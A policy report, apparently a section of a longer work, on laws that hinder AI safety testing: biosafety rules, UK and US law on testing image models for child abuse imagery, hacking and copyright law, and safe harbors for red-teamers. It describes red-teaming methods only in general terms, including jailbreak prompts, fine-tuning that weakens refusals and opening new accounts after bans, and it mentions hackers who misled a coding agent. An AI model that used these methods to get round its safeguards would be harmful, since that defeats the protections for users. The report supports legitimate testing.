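None of this would affect most testing soon. Jaime Yassif, who supports tiered access in a post for NTI, thinks withdrawing data already online would probably be futile and could harm useful research. She would apply the controls to the much larger datasets that laboratories will produce in coming years. She says supporters haven't decided whether the controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader range. Steph Guerra, lead author of a similar recommendation from RAND, told Owens for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that tiers could let legitimate scientists use the riskiest datasets while large public projects keep producing data for medicine.

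A shortage of testing is currently a bigger problem than restricted data. Axios quotes the proposal as saying that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments".

### Have biosafety rules obstructed AI tests?

There is good evidence that recent policy has delayed biology research. The projects suspended in 2025 included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen and the work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. Gronvall believes the July policy will discourage infectious disease research in general. 虎嗅网 also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict.

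There is no public account of these rules stopping an AI evaluation. The best-known tests avoid dangerous agents. Exams such as the Virology Capabilities Test need no laboratory, Active Site used a virus common in gene therapy, and the researchers who built AI-designed viruses chose ones that infect bacteria. The 2025 *Science* study of synthesis screening used only digital sequences.

This could mean that the rules are harmless, or that they have deterred testers from more realistic work. The second explanation is possible, since experiments that testers decided not to propose would not appear in the published record. But testers also have strong reasons apart from the rules to avoid dangerous organisms, including cost and staff safety.

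The rules would interfere little with repeating that trial with a current model. None of the four federal rules in the table would apply to a privately funded trial in a private laboratory, although the company might have to follow local rules and answer a supplier's questions. At a university with NIH funding, a biosafety committee would oversee the work, and from October 2027 the university would have to buy its DNA from a certified supplier. This would add paperwork, but the university would have time to complete it while planning the trial.

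Using a listed pathogen would make the trial practically impossible, because the laboratory would have to register and every beginner would need federal clearance to handle the agent. Here the rules do obstruct a test, and they should, because the trial would have people chosen for their inexperience handle a deadly organism when researchers can answer most of the same question with a harmless virus.

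The hardest case is a test of whether an AI model can make a pathogen more dangerous. Experts can judge the model's design on paper, but only an experiment could prove that it works, and a successful experiment would create the hazard the test was meant to prevent. The July policy denies federal money to such an experiment, but a private company could still try it with an organism that isn't on the select agent list. That gap is a worse problem than any publicly documented case of the rules obstructing a safety test.

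### GovAI's case for preventing accidents

In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman of the research group GovAI argue that accidents deserve more attention in debates about AI and biology, which usually focus on people who intend harm. Laboratory accidents have long caused harm, both in ordinary research and in secret weapons programs. AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments and lets each person attempt more of them, so the number of accidents may rise even if no single experiment becomes riskier.

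Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about what they call "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists, new companies and poorly equipped laboratories. These actors mostly mean no harm, but they work outside or at the edges of the usual safety systems. An AI company that opens its first laboratory to test a model could easily be one, especially since the federal rules on biosafety committees would not apply to it.

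GovAI's argument is a forecast and includes no estimate of how many accidents AI will cause. The reasoning is still sound, because accidents tend to increase when less experienced people do more laboratory work. Many of the remedies would also help against deliberate misuse. For example, dangerous materials are harder to spill or steal if a laboratory tracks them and limits who can reach them.

GovAI proposes four first steps. Developers would require anyone seeking access to models with high-risk biological abilities to prove that they meet biosafety standards. A central registry would record accidents and near misses that involve AI. Insurers, funders and investors would check a laboratory's safety before backing it. Automated laboratories, where software runs the experiments, would get containment standards and rules on when to halt an experiment for review.

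The first step would affect evaluators because they often need the same models with fewer safeguards than the public gets. Proof of biosafety is a reasonable condition for teams that plan to follow a model's advice in a laboratory, and it would cover private companies that the funding rules don't. It would make little sense for teams that only ask the model questions, since they have no laboratory to certify. Developers should base the requirement on what the tester plans to do, and ask teams that only pose questions for proof that they can keep the answers secure.

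## Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

Testing whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is legally risky because the images themselves are illegal. Working only on a computer lets a biology test avoid most laboratory rules, but it doesn't remove this risk. UK law bans making or possessing an indecent photograph of a child, and it treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph the same way. US federal law bans computer-generated images that a viewer couldn't tell from photographs of a real child. If the model complies with even one request, the tester may have committed a serious crime by finding the fault they were looking for.

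The British government accepts that the law has prevented tests. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote as a Home Office minister that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested for child sexual abuse imagery. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a repair had worked. This is better evidence that the law obstructs testing than the lawyers' warnings about export controls, because it comes from the government whose law is at issue.

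The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026). The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The factsheet reports this as a 26,385% increase, which implies that the IWF found 13 in 2024. About two thirds of the videos fell into the most severe legal category.

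These figures don't show which models produced the material, so they can't show how much of it better testing would have prevented. According to the factsheet, offenders adapt ordinary models by training them on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. Testing a commercial image service won't stop someone who already has an adapted model. But testing could improve the services that most people use, and it could help developers find problems before they publish a model's weights.

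### How the UK defense is meant to work

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, the power to create a defense for authorized testers. The act doesn't protect anyone by itself. Several things have to happen first:

1. The government drafts regulations, after consulting the Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on anything within their powers.
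2. Both houses of Parliament approve the draft.
3. The Secretary of State authorizes a particular tester and sets conditions.
4. The tester works within those conditions, and can then rely on the defense against a prosecution.

Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual testers. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) calls the choice of a tester "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and says authorizations may need to change quickly. A minister could authorize a company, an outside organization or part of the government, such as UK AISI.

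The act covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing, for either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, which would suit a police laboratory examining a seized computer. The other is to find out whether a technology could be used to create it, which is what the developer of an ordinary image model needs to know. "In connection with" could cover storing an image or showing it to the engineer repairing the filter. It is less clear that it would cover using the images to train a better filter, because that goes beyond testing. A developer that plans to train on the images should ask for the authorization to mention it.

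The regulations may let the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw an authorization, and may require testers to pay fees to cover the government's costs. They may also make it an offense to break an authorization's conditions, punishable only by a fine, but a tester who breaks them could also lose the defense and be prosecuted for the original offense.

The minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" in the House of Lords debate on the power, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned an expert group on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and looking after the researchers. The act leaves all these details to the regulations and the individual authorizations.

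Scotland has its own criminal law on this material, so the UK government has to consult Scottish ministers but doesn't need their consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* records that a committee questioned both governments about the power in January 2026. The committee's general worry is that the Scottish Parliament has no formal way to examine regulations that UK ministers make in devolved areas.

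### Offenses on the list

The first version of the power covered only tools for making child abuse images. The government widened it in November 2025, and section 112 now lists the offenses for which regulations can provide a defense. The table shows the main ones in England and Wales.

| Material or conduct | Can the testing defense cover it? |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including AI images that look like photographs | Yes |
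| Drawings and other non-photographic sexual images of children | Yes |
| Text that gives advice on abusing children | Yes |
| Tools made or adapted to create child abuse images | Yes |
| Sexual images of real adults made or shared without consent | Yes |
| Extreme pornography, and pornography showing strangulation | Yes |
| Pornography showing someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16 | Not under the new 2026 offense |
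| Pornography showing sex between relatives | No |

The list therefore applies to chatbots as well as image models. Hanson's letter mentions advice on grooming, which a text model could give. A tester who saved the answer might possess what UK law calls a "paedophile manual".

The two exclusions at the bottom of the table come from the same act. Its new pornography offenses took effect on November 6, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). A realistic AI image of a child could fall under both the older law on indecent photographs, which is on the list, and the new offense on images of under-16s, which isn't. An authorized tester might then have a complete defense to the first charge but not the second.

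The risk of prosecution is probably small. The new offense has a defense for anyone with "a legitimate reason" for possessing the image, and an official authorization would be good evidence of one. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to any prosecution. Still, the Secretary of State can add offenses to the list by regulation, and adding this one before the first authorized test would be sensible.

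### What a tester in Britain can do today

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026. The government does not appear to have made any regulations under them or named an authorized tester, so the defense probably doesn't protect anyone yet. Before planning a test that could produce an image, a developer should ask the Home Office whether this has changed.

UK law already protects people who need to make an indecent image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime, which may be why Hanson said some companies face legal risk rather than a complete ban. An authorization settles the question beforehand, whereas without one the developer would have to make that argument in court, after its staff had been charged with a child sex offense.

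The new offense of making or possessing an image generator designed to produce CSAM carries up to five years in prison, but it had not come into force by August 2026. The factsheet says the offense won't criminalize AI developers, because it targets people who adapt models to make CSAM. However, an evaluator who wants to know how easily an offender could adapt an open model may have to adapt a copy, which is close to what the offense describes. If ministers bring the offense into force before the testing regulations, that research will become riskier than it is now.

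A British minister's authorization also has no force in the United States. If a British tester sends requests to a model running on servers in California, the illegal image may first appear there. An American developer would need to run the model in Britain or obtain separate protection in the United States.

### The position in the United States

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that federal law gives no protection to companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only group the federal government authorizes to handle the material.

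Federal law has a narrow defense for someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defense could help a tester who got an illegal image by accident while testing for something else. It would be a poor basis for a planned test, because the test might produce a third image and would need to keep a record.

Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing child sexual abuse material, but a state exemption can't stop a federal prosecution. A promise from federal prosecutors not to bring charges wouldn't bind a state either. Testers therefore need protection under both federal and state law, or a federal law that overrides state laws.

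The law on AI-generated images is less settled in the US than in Britain because of the US Constitution. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about obscene material in a private home. The judge let other charges stand, including production, and the government appealed. A company couldn't safely base a testing program on that reasoning, since its staff would be making images at work. Gullon-Scott (2026) addresses the difference between the two countries in an article for forensic investigators, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*.

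There is direct evidence that American law has held back safety work. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, told Mithani that it would do more red-teaming and research on models if it could. David Rust-Smith, one of its senior engineers, blamed "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners allowed to store and review CSAM, which slows development.

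It is harder to tell what testing the large AI companies do. Several, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to safety principles from Thorn that include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material but didn't describe their methods. So the law hasn't stopped all testing, but it gives companies a reason not to discuss theirs.

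### Pfefferkorn's safe harbor

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a July 2025 report on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor. It would let technology companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn says red-teamers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders face no such limits.

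To keep offenders from posing as safety staff, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for or contract with a particular company. This would cover a hired evaluator but not an academic who downloads an open model and tests it independently. Excluding the academic is a loss, because the model may then go untested. The limit is still a reasonable place to start, since a company can supervise its contractors and answer for them. Congress could later let a government body approve independent researchers individually, as the British scheme would.

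Pfefferkorn considers three alternatives that don't need Congress:

- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute testers. It made a similar promise to good-faith security researchers in 2022.
- The president could issue an executive order.
- Individual companies could make private agreements with the department, though this would be impractical for a whole industry.

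A later administration could withdraw a comfort letter or an order at any time. This matters more here than in most areas of law because federal felonies involving CSAM have no statute of limitations. A tester who relied on a letter in 2027 and was charged in 2035 would have a good argument, but would have to present it to a judge. A comfort letter would still be useful because the department could issue it quickly and it would cover many companies at once.

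Pfefferkorn says legal protection for red-teaming is politically difficult because some in Congress see it as a favor to Big Tech. To get past this, Pfefferkorn suggests following the model of the REPORT Act of 2024, a short law that required companies to keep their CSAM reports for a year so that police had time to use them. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

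### Bills about data, liability and testing

Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced one of several bills in Congress on AI and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Their bill is meant to remove CSAM from the data that developers use to train models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*, it would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, and would fund research on detecting CSAM. Because that protection concerns training data, a company that had cleaned its data would still have no clear right to test whether its model can produce CSAM.

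Other bills would add penalties or allow lawsuits. The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host the material, and in June 2026 two senators tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 1283, would prohibit child pornography produced with AI, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). These bills could give developers stronger reasons to prevent illegal output, but their stated aims don't include protecting people who test for such output. If Congress passes one of them, it should add a testing exception at the same time.

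Filtering the training data is not a substitute for testing either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about a harmless experiment in which researchers automatically removed about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and is not direct evidence about abuse imagery, but it suggests that a developer can't assume a model trained on filtered data has lost the ability to combine what remains.

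### Testing without making the images

Most testers have to rely on lawful substitutes. One is to test separately whether a model can create images of children and whether it can create images of nude adults. Thorn reasons that a model that can do both can also create sexual images of children. Both tests are legal if the child image is innocent and the adult is fictional or has consented.

Testing separately whether a model can draw children and nudity is an easy way to identify models that need strong safeguards. But most good general-purpose image models can draw children, and many can draw nudity, so the test wouldn't show which of them have safeguards that work. A good result isn't conclusive either, since Redmiles's experiment shows that a model may combine concepts even after most examples of one of them are removed from its training data.

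Testing with adult content alone is more useful for services that ban all sexual images than for those that allow adult pornography. If a service bans all sexual images, a tester can check whether it blocks sexual images of fictional adults, and a failure is a serious warning that it may not block those of children either. If a service allows adult pornography, its protection for children depends on recognizing that a person shown is a child, which a test with adult content doesn't examine.

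Testers can also measure refusals by disconnecting the image generator, sending the model requests it should reject, and counting how many it accepts. Disconnecting the generator prevents an illegal image and gives the tester a good answer to any accusation of trying to make one. But an accepted request doesn't show what the picture would have contained. The model might have drawn something harmless, or a second filter might have blocked the finished image. The test can also miss failures, because an innocent-looking request could pass a text filter and still lead to an illegal picture.

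A developer that can't get legal protection should use all these methods together and treat a bad result on any of them as enough reason to strengthen its safeguards, without needing an illegal image as proof. The methods are weakest when the developer has made its repairs and wants to know whether they are good enough. If the model is offered as a closed service, the developer can partly make up for this by watching for failures after release. A developer that publishes weights loses that opportunity, so it has the strongest case for an authorized test.

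### Abuse of the defense and harm to people

The most obvious objection to a testing defense is that offenders will try to use it. The British design deals with this well because testers need permission before they start, so an offender caught with illegal images can't invent an authorization afterward. Ministers can also withdraw permission. Pfefferkorn's employment test is easier to satisfy, since someone could set up a company and hire themselves. A US law could reduce that risk by requiring companies to register their testing programs in advance.

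Another objection is that a test can harm the children it is supposed to protect. An AI image may show a real child's face or draw on abuse images in the model's training data. The IWF found a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. For these victims, a new image in a company's test records is another violation, even if only three employees see it. Testing an ordinary image model does not require naming or imitating a real child, and an authorization could forbid doing so.

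Testers can also keep the number of illegal images small. If a model produces none in response to 300 varied requests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 1% of requests like these. If the model produces illegal images on its fifth and ninth attempts, the tester already knows that the safeguards are inadequate and can stop.

The people who review the images may suffer too. The British plan for an expert group takes this into account, but the group can only reduce the harm. Automatic screening can limit how many images anyone sees, though a person may still have to look when the software's result is uncertain. Employers should ask for volunteers and let them leave the work without giving a reason.

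These objections support strict conditions on testing, but not a complete ban. Under a ban, offenders may be the first to discover that a model can make abuse images, and they will make far more of them than a tester would and won't delete them.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Some campaigners think the British defense requires too little of developers. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan in November 2025 but said testing should not be optional. In January 2026, a Member of Parliament asked ministers to consider mandatory testing of generative models for CSAM, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Intimate Image Abuse* (2026). Another written question was about the effect of a legal requirement.

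Section 111 allows testing but doesn't require it. A developer that would rather not know what its model can do is free not to apply for permission. The fees could make this worse, because only companies careful enough to apply would pay them.

The campaigners are right that a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously. But developers can't be required to run these tests until the regulations are in place, because testing would still be a crime. Britain would also need enough authorized testers to serve small companies that can't run a secure program themselves. Once it has them, the requirement should apply first to developers that plan to publish the weights of realistic image models.

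## Hacking law, copyright law and terms of service

An independent researcher can start testing a public AI model without asking anyone, as long as the test avoids illegal images and controlled weapons information. But without a contract, the researcher has no written permission for the work. Suppose a doctoral student in the United States pays for an ordinary chatbot subscription and tests how easily a user can get the model to answer requests it normally refuses. The company could close the student's account for breaking its terms of service. In principle, it could also sue under two federal laws, one against hacking and the other against bypassing technical locks. Losing the account is by far the most likely outcome, and the only one of the three with documented cases.

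### Losing the account

A developer's terms of service are a contract, and they normally require users to follow a usage policy that lists forbidden requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what researchers do to find a model's weaknesses. The terms let companies close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Of the seven companies the paper compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process.

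In the best-documented case, Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, found that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney banned Southen after the first results appeared. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action or a permanent ban.

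The same document describes a team that compared ways of defeating chatbots' safeguards. The team left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study and ran only a small experiment on it, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts. Baidu's enforcement reduced what the researchers learned about a widely used product.

A student can avoid the problem by choosing a model with downloadable weights, since there is no account to close. Longpre and colleagues report that this is one reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama models. The license can still impose conditions. Llama 2's, for example, ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation. A student who tests a downloaded model also learns little about the filters around a commercial chatbot.

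### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also allows civil lawsuits, usually only if the victim lost at least $5,000 within a year. A commercial chatbot runs on the developer's computers, so the legal question is whether sending it a forbidden request counts as unauthorized access.

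A student who types a prompt that a company's terms of service forbid probably doesn't violate the federal hacking law if the company still lets the student use the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he did not exceed his authorized access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse the parts that are open. The student is in much the same position. *Van Buren* did not involve an AI model, though, and a developer could argue that a safeguard closes off part of the system.

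A ban makes the student's position worse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. Someone who opens a second account after a ban could face the same argument, particularly if the developer also sent a written demand to stop.

Criminal charges are unlikely. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (May 2022) directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds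 that the department will also not prosecute most people whose only offense is exceeding the access their contract allows. That may help the student more, because it doesn't require showing that the work was security research.

AI safety tests often fall outside that description. A chatbot that reveals another customer's messages has a security flaw, but if it produces racist text or sexual images of a real adult, many lawyers would call that a harmful output rather than a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing legal protections and company disclosure policies generally don't cover such problems.

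Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also leaves the company free to sue. Like a comfort letter on CSAM testing, the policy would not bind a later administration or state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' hacking laws, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. But JD Supra's *DOJ Issues New Guidance* reports that federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing a case. This makes an inexperienced prosecutor less likely to charge a researcher by mistake.

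The meaning of authorization may soon change. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclose.io project, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reported in August that the Justice and Homeland Security departments were due on October 11 to release operating procedures under a new memorandum. It predicted that courts would cite any language in the procedures about "authorized" access. A university lawyer advising the student should read the procedures alongside the 2022 policy.

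### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and software counts as such a work. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An exemption already covers good-faith security research, but it is no defense against other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

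In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a wider exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this would have included research on outputs that are biased, sexually explicit or infringing. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, told the Copyright Office that the many signatories to a letter of support showed that the law was probably deterring research. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote asking for specific protections. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. Her recommendation differed from the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that the office must consult.

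Perlmutter's reason was that section 1201 did not prohibit the methods the researchers had described. Under the law, a lock requires the user to supply something, such as a password, to get in. A student who opens a new account supplies a valid password, even if the company didn't want to issue one. A rate limit, which stops a user from sending too many requests in a short time, only requires the user to wait.

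The office applied the same reasoning to safeguards. Researchers often use jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get an answer the model should refuse. The office found that a nearly infinite variety of prompts pass a chatbot's filters without any key, so the filters don't control access in the way the law requires. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the system like any other prompt and doesn't disable anything. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals too, but because this can happen by accident during harmless training, the office doubted that the refusals were access controls at all.

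The table compares the office's view with the likely position under the CFAA, which the office did not decide.

| What the student does | Section 1201, as the Copyright Office reads it | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sends jailbreak prompts from a valid account | Not covered | Probably lawful |
| Spaces out requests to stay within a rate limit | Not covered | Probably lawful |
| Weakens refusals through the company's own fine-tuning service | Probably not covered | Probably lawful |
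| Opens a new account after a ban | Not covered | Uncertain, and riskier after a written order to stay away |
| Breaks into the login system | Could be covered | Illegal without permission |

Everything in the table except spacing out requests can also breach the terms of service. The Copyright Office said it was not approving of researchers who breach them. Suzy Wilson, an official at the office quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the refusal to grant an exemption was not a statement about the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

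The refusal was therefore better news for most chatbot testers than it sounded. A student who receives a legal threat based on section 1201 can now quote the government's analysis in reply. But that analysis is advice to the Librarian, not a court judgment, so a judge could disagree with it. It also doesn't help someone who has to break encryption. For example, a researcher who decrypts an AI model shipped on a phone to look for security flaws can use the existing exemption, but one who decrypts it to check for racial bias probably can't.

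### The exemptions for 2027 to 2030

Exemptions expire after three years, so supporters must petition to renew them. Blaze and Bellovin did this for security research in 2026 with their *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. The security research exemption should therefore last until October 2030.

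The office has also sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Anyone who needs to bypass encryption for AI research that isn't about security can check the office's October 28 notice to see whether a class covers the work. The 2024 decision shows that supporters would need to describe a particular study that required breaking a real lock and that researchers abandoned because of section 1201.

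The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) concerns only the act of bypassing a lock. The office can permit that act, but it has no power to lift the separate ban on supplying tools for it. Even under a generous exemption, a researcher could lawfully decrypt the phone's model and still break the law by giving the decryption program to another team that wanted to repeat the work.

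### Exploit code in Britain and Germany

A test of a model's hacking skill may leave the researcher with a working exploit. US federal law has no general ban on possessing one, so an American student who runs the code only on their own machine faces little legal risk for having it. Other countries have laws that restrict the tools themselves.

In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends mostly on intent. Making or obtaining a hacking tool is an offense if the person intends someone to use it for a computer crime, or obtains it in order to supply it for one. Possessing a tool for an honest test is not an offense. Sharing one carries more risk, because supplying it is an offense if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. A researcher who posts an exploit on a forum popular with criminals may meet that condition, but one who sends it to the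 company that maintains the software does not. The maximum sentence is two years.

Germany's equivalent, section 202c of the criminal code, depends more on what the program is for. It punishes preparing a computer crime by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime, also with up to two years in prison. Security professionals feared that it would ban their ordinary tools. The Federal Constitutional Court largely eased that fear in 2009, when it held that the section does not cover a program merely because a criminal could use it, and that a tester with the system owner's permission is not preparing a crime. An exploit that a model wrote for one flaw is harder to describe as a general-purpose tool, so a German tester should keep a record of the permission and the purpose.

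In 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password found in a company's software to open its customer database, even though the programmer then reported the flaw. The conviction concerned access, not tools, but it still gives German researchers reason to worry. The Justice Ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have protected researchers who meant to report what they found. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft went no further. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

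Britain has moved slowly too. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. The same month, Portugal enacted a law that exempts security research from punishment if the researcher reports the flaw promptly, does no more than is needed to find it and makes no improper profit. *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed a similar proposal in Latvia, where public consultation closed on August 28. These reforms mostly protect people who examine other people's systems, so they would matter much more to an AI tester who used a model to look for flaws in a live website than to one who used it only on simulated machines.

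### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the work as authorized under the CFAA, bring no claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid such testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith.

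A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer an appeal when it restricted one, and restore any it had restricted unfairly. It would also review research proposals promptly and independently, and not reject research because the results might embarrass it.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. They could not disrupt services, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

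The most important detail of a safe harbor is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in early 2024, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. This promise gives little reassurance to someone about to publish an embarrassing result, because the company can withdraw it when the researcher needs it. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct to someone other than the company, in court if necessary.

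"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested two ways to stop companies from favoring friendly researchers. Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, and each institution would be responsible for any misuse through its own access keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. A company that didn't want to share the decision could instead publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and explain its refusals.

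A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution or from a third party's lawsuit. For example, it would not make generating child sexual abuse material legal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this and asked governments to provide guidelines and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

### The evidence that rules deter researchers

Longpre and colleagues say they knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' identities. The rest of their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers described putting off work or choosing milder tests for fear of losing access, and others said they shared findings only with friends because they didn't know what they could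 safely publish.

Including Baidu, suspensions have been reported at five companies, but only one researcher has been named and there is no total count. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor the Copyright Office cites a case in which an AI developer sued someone over a good-faith safety test. The closest example in the paper is OpenAI's defense against *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. The newspaper is a large company with its own lawyers, but the argument might still alarm a graduate student.

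The Copyright Office found no specific example in this evidence of research that section 1201 had deterred or stopped, and it listed many studies of commercial models that had gone ahead without apparent trouble. It also noted that Southen had finished the project despite the bans. Longpre and colleagues themselves cite more than a dozen published attacks on released models and say OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax".

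The office was right about section 1201, the only law it had to consider. Its findings are weaker evidence about deterrence in general, because counting papers misses studies that were never started. Longpre and colleagues admit that their own sample has the same flaw, since it includes only people who chose to do the research. As a warning of what could follow, they cite a 2023 report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social media platform X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI models. A survey asking researchers which tests they had dropped, and why, would do more to settle the question of deterrence than another legal analysis.

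On current evidence, account suspensions have obstructed some tests, and fear of suspension has probably changed others. Fear of lawsuits is understandable, but it is based mainly on what the laws might allow.

### If attackers say they are researchers

A safe harbor could give attackers an excuse, and the state-sponsored hackers who misled Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 used a similar one. If a company promised not to close researchers' accounts, the fraudsters it suspended might all claim to be researchers.

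Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Someone who steals data, harms users or never reports the flaw has broken the conditions and can't claim the safe harbor. Anything that was already illegal remains so. Similarly, the Justice Department may prosecute hackers who find a flaw and demand money to keep quiet about it, even if they call it research.

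This answer is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, when there is evidence of what the person did. It is less convincing for accounts, because a company has to decide within seconds whether to answer a request for help with a pathogen, and if it answers an attacker, it cannot take the information back. Longpre and colleagues accept that exemptions from moderation may need review in advance.

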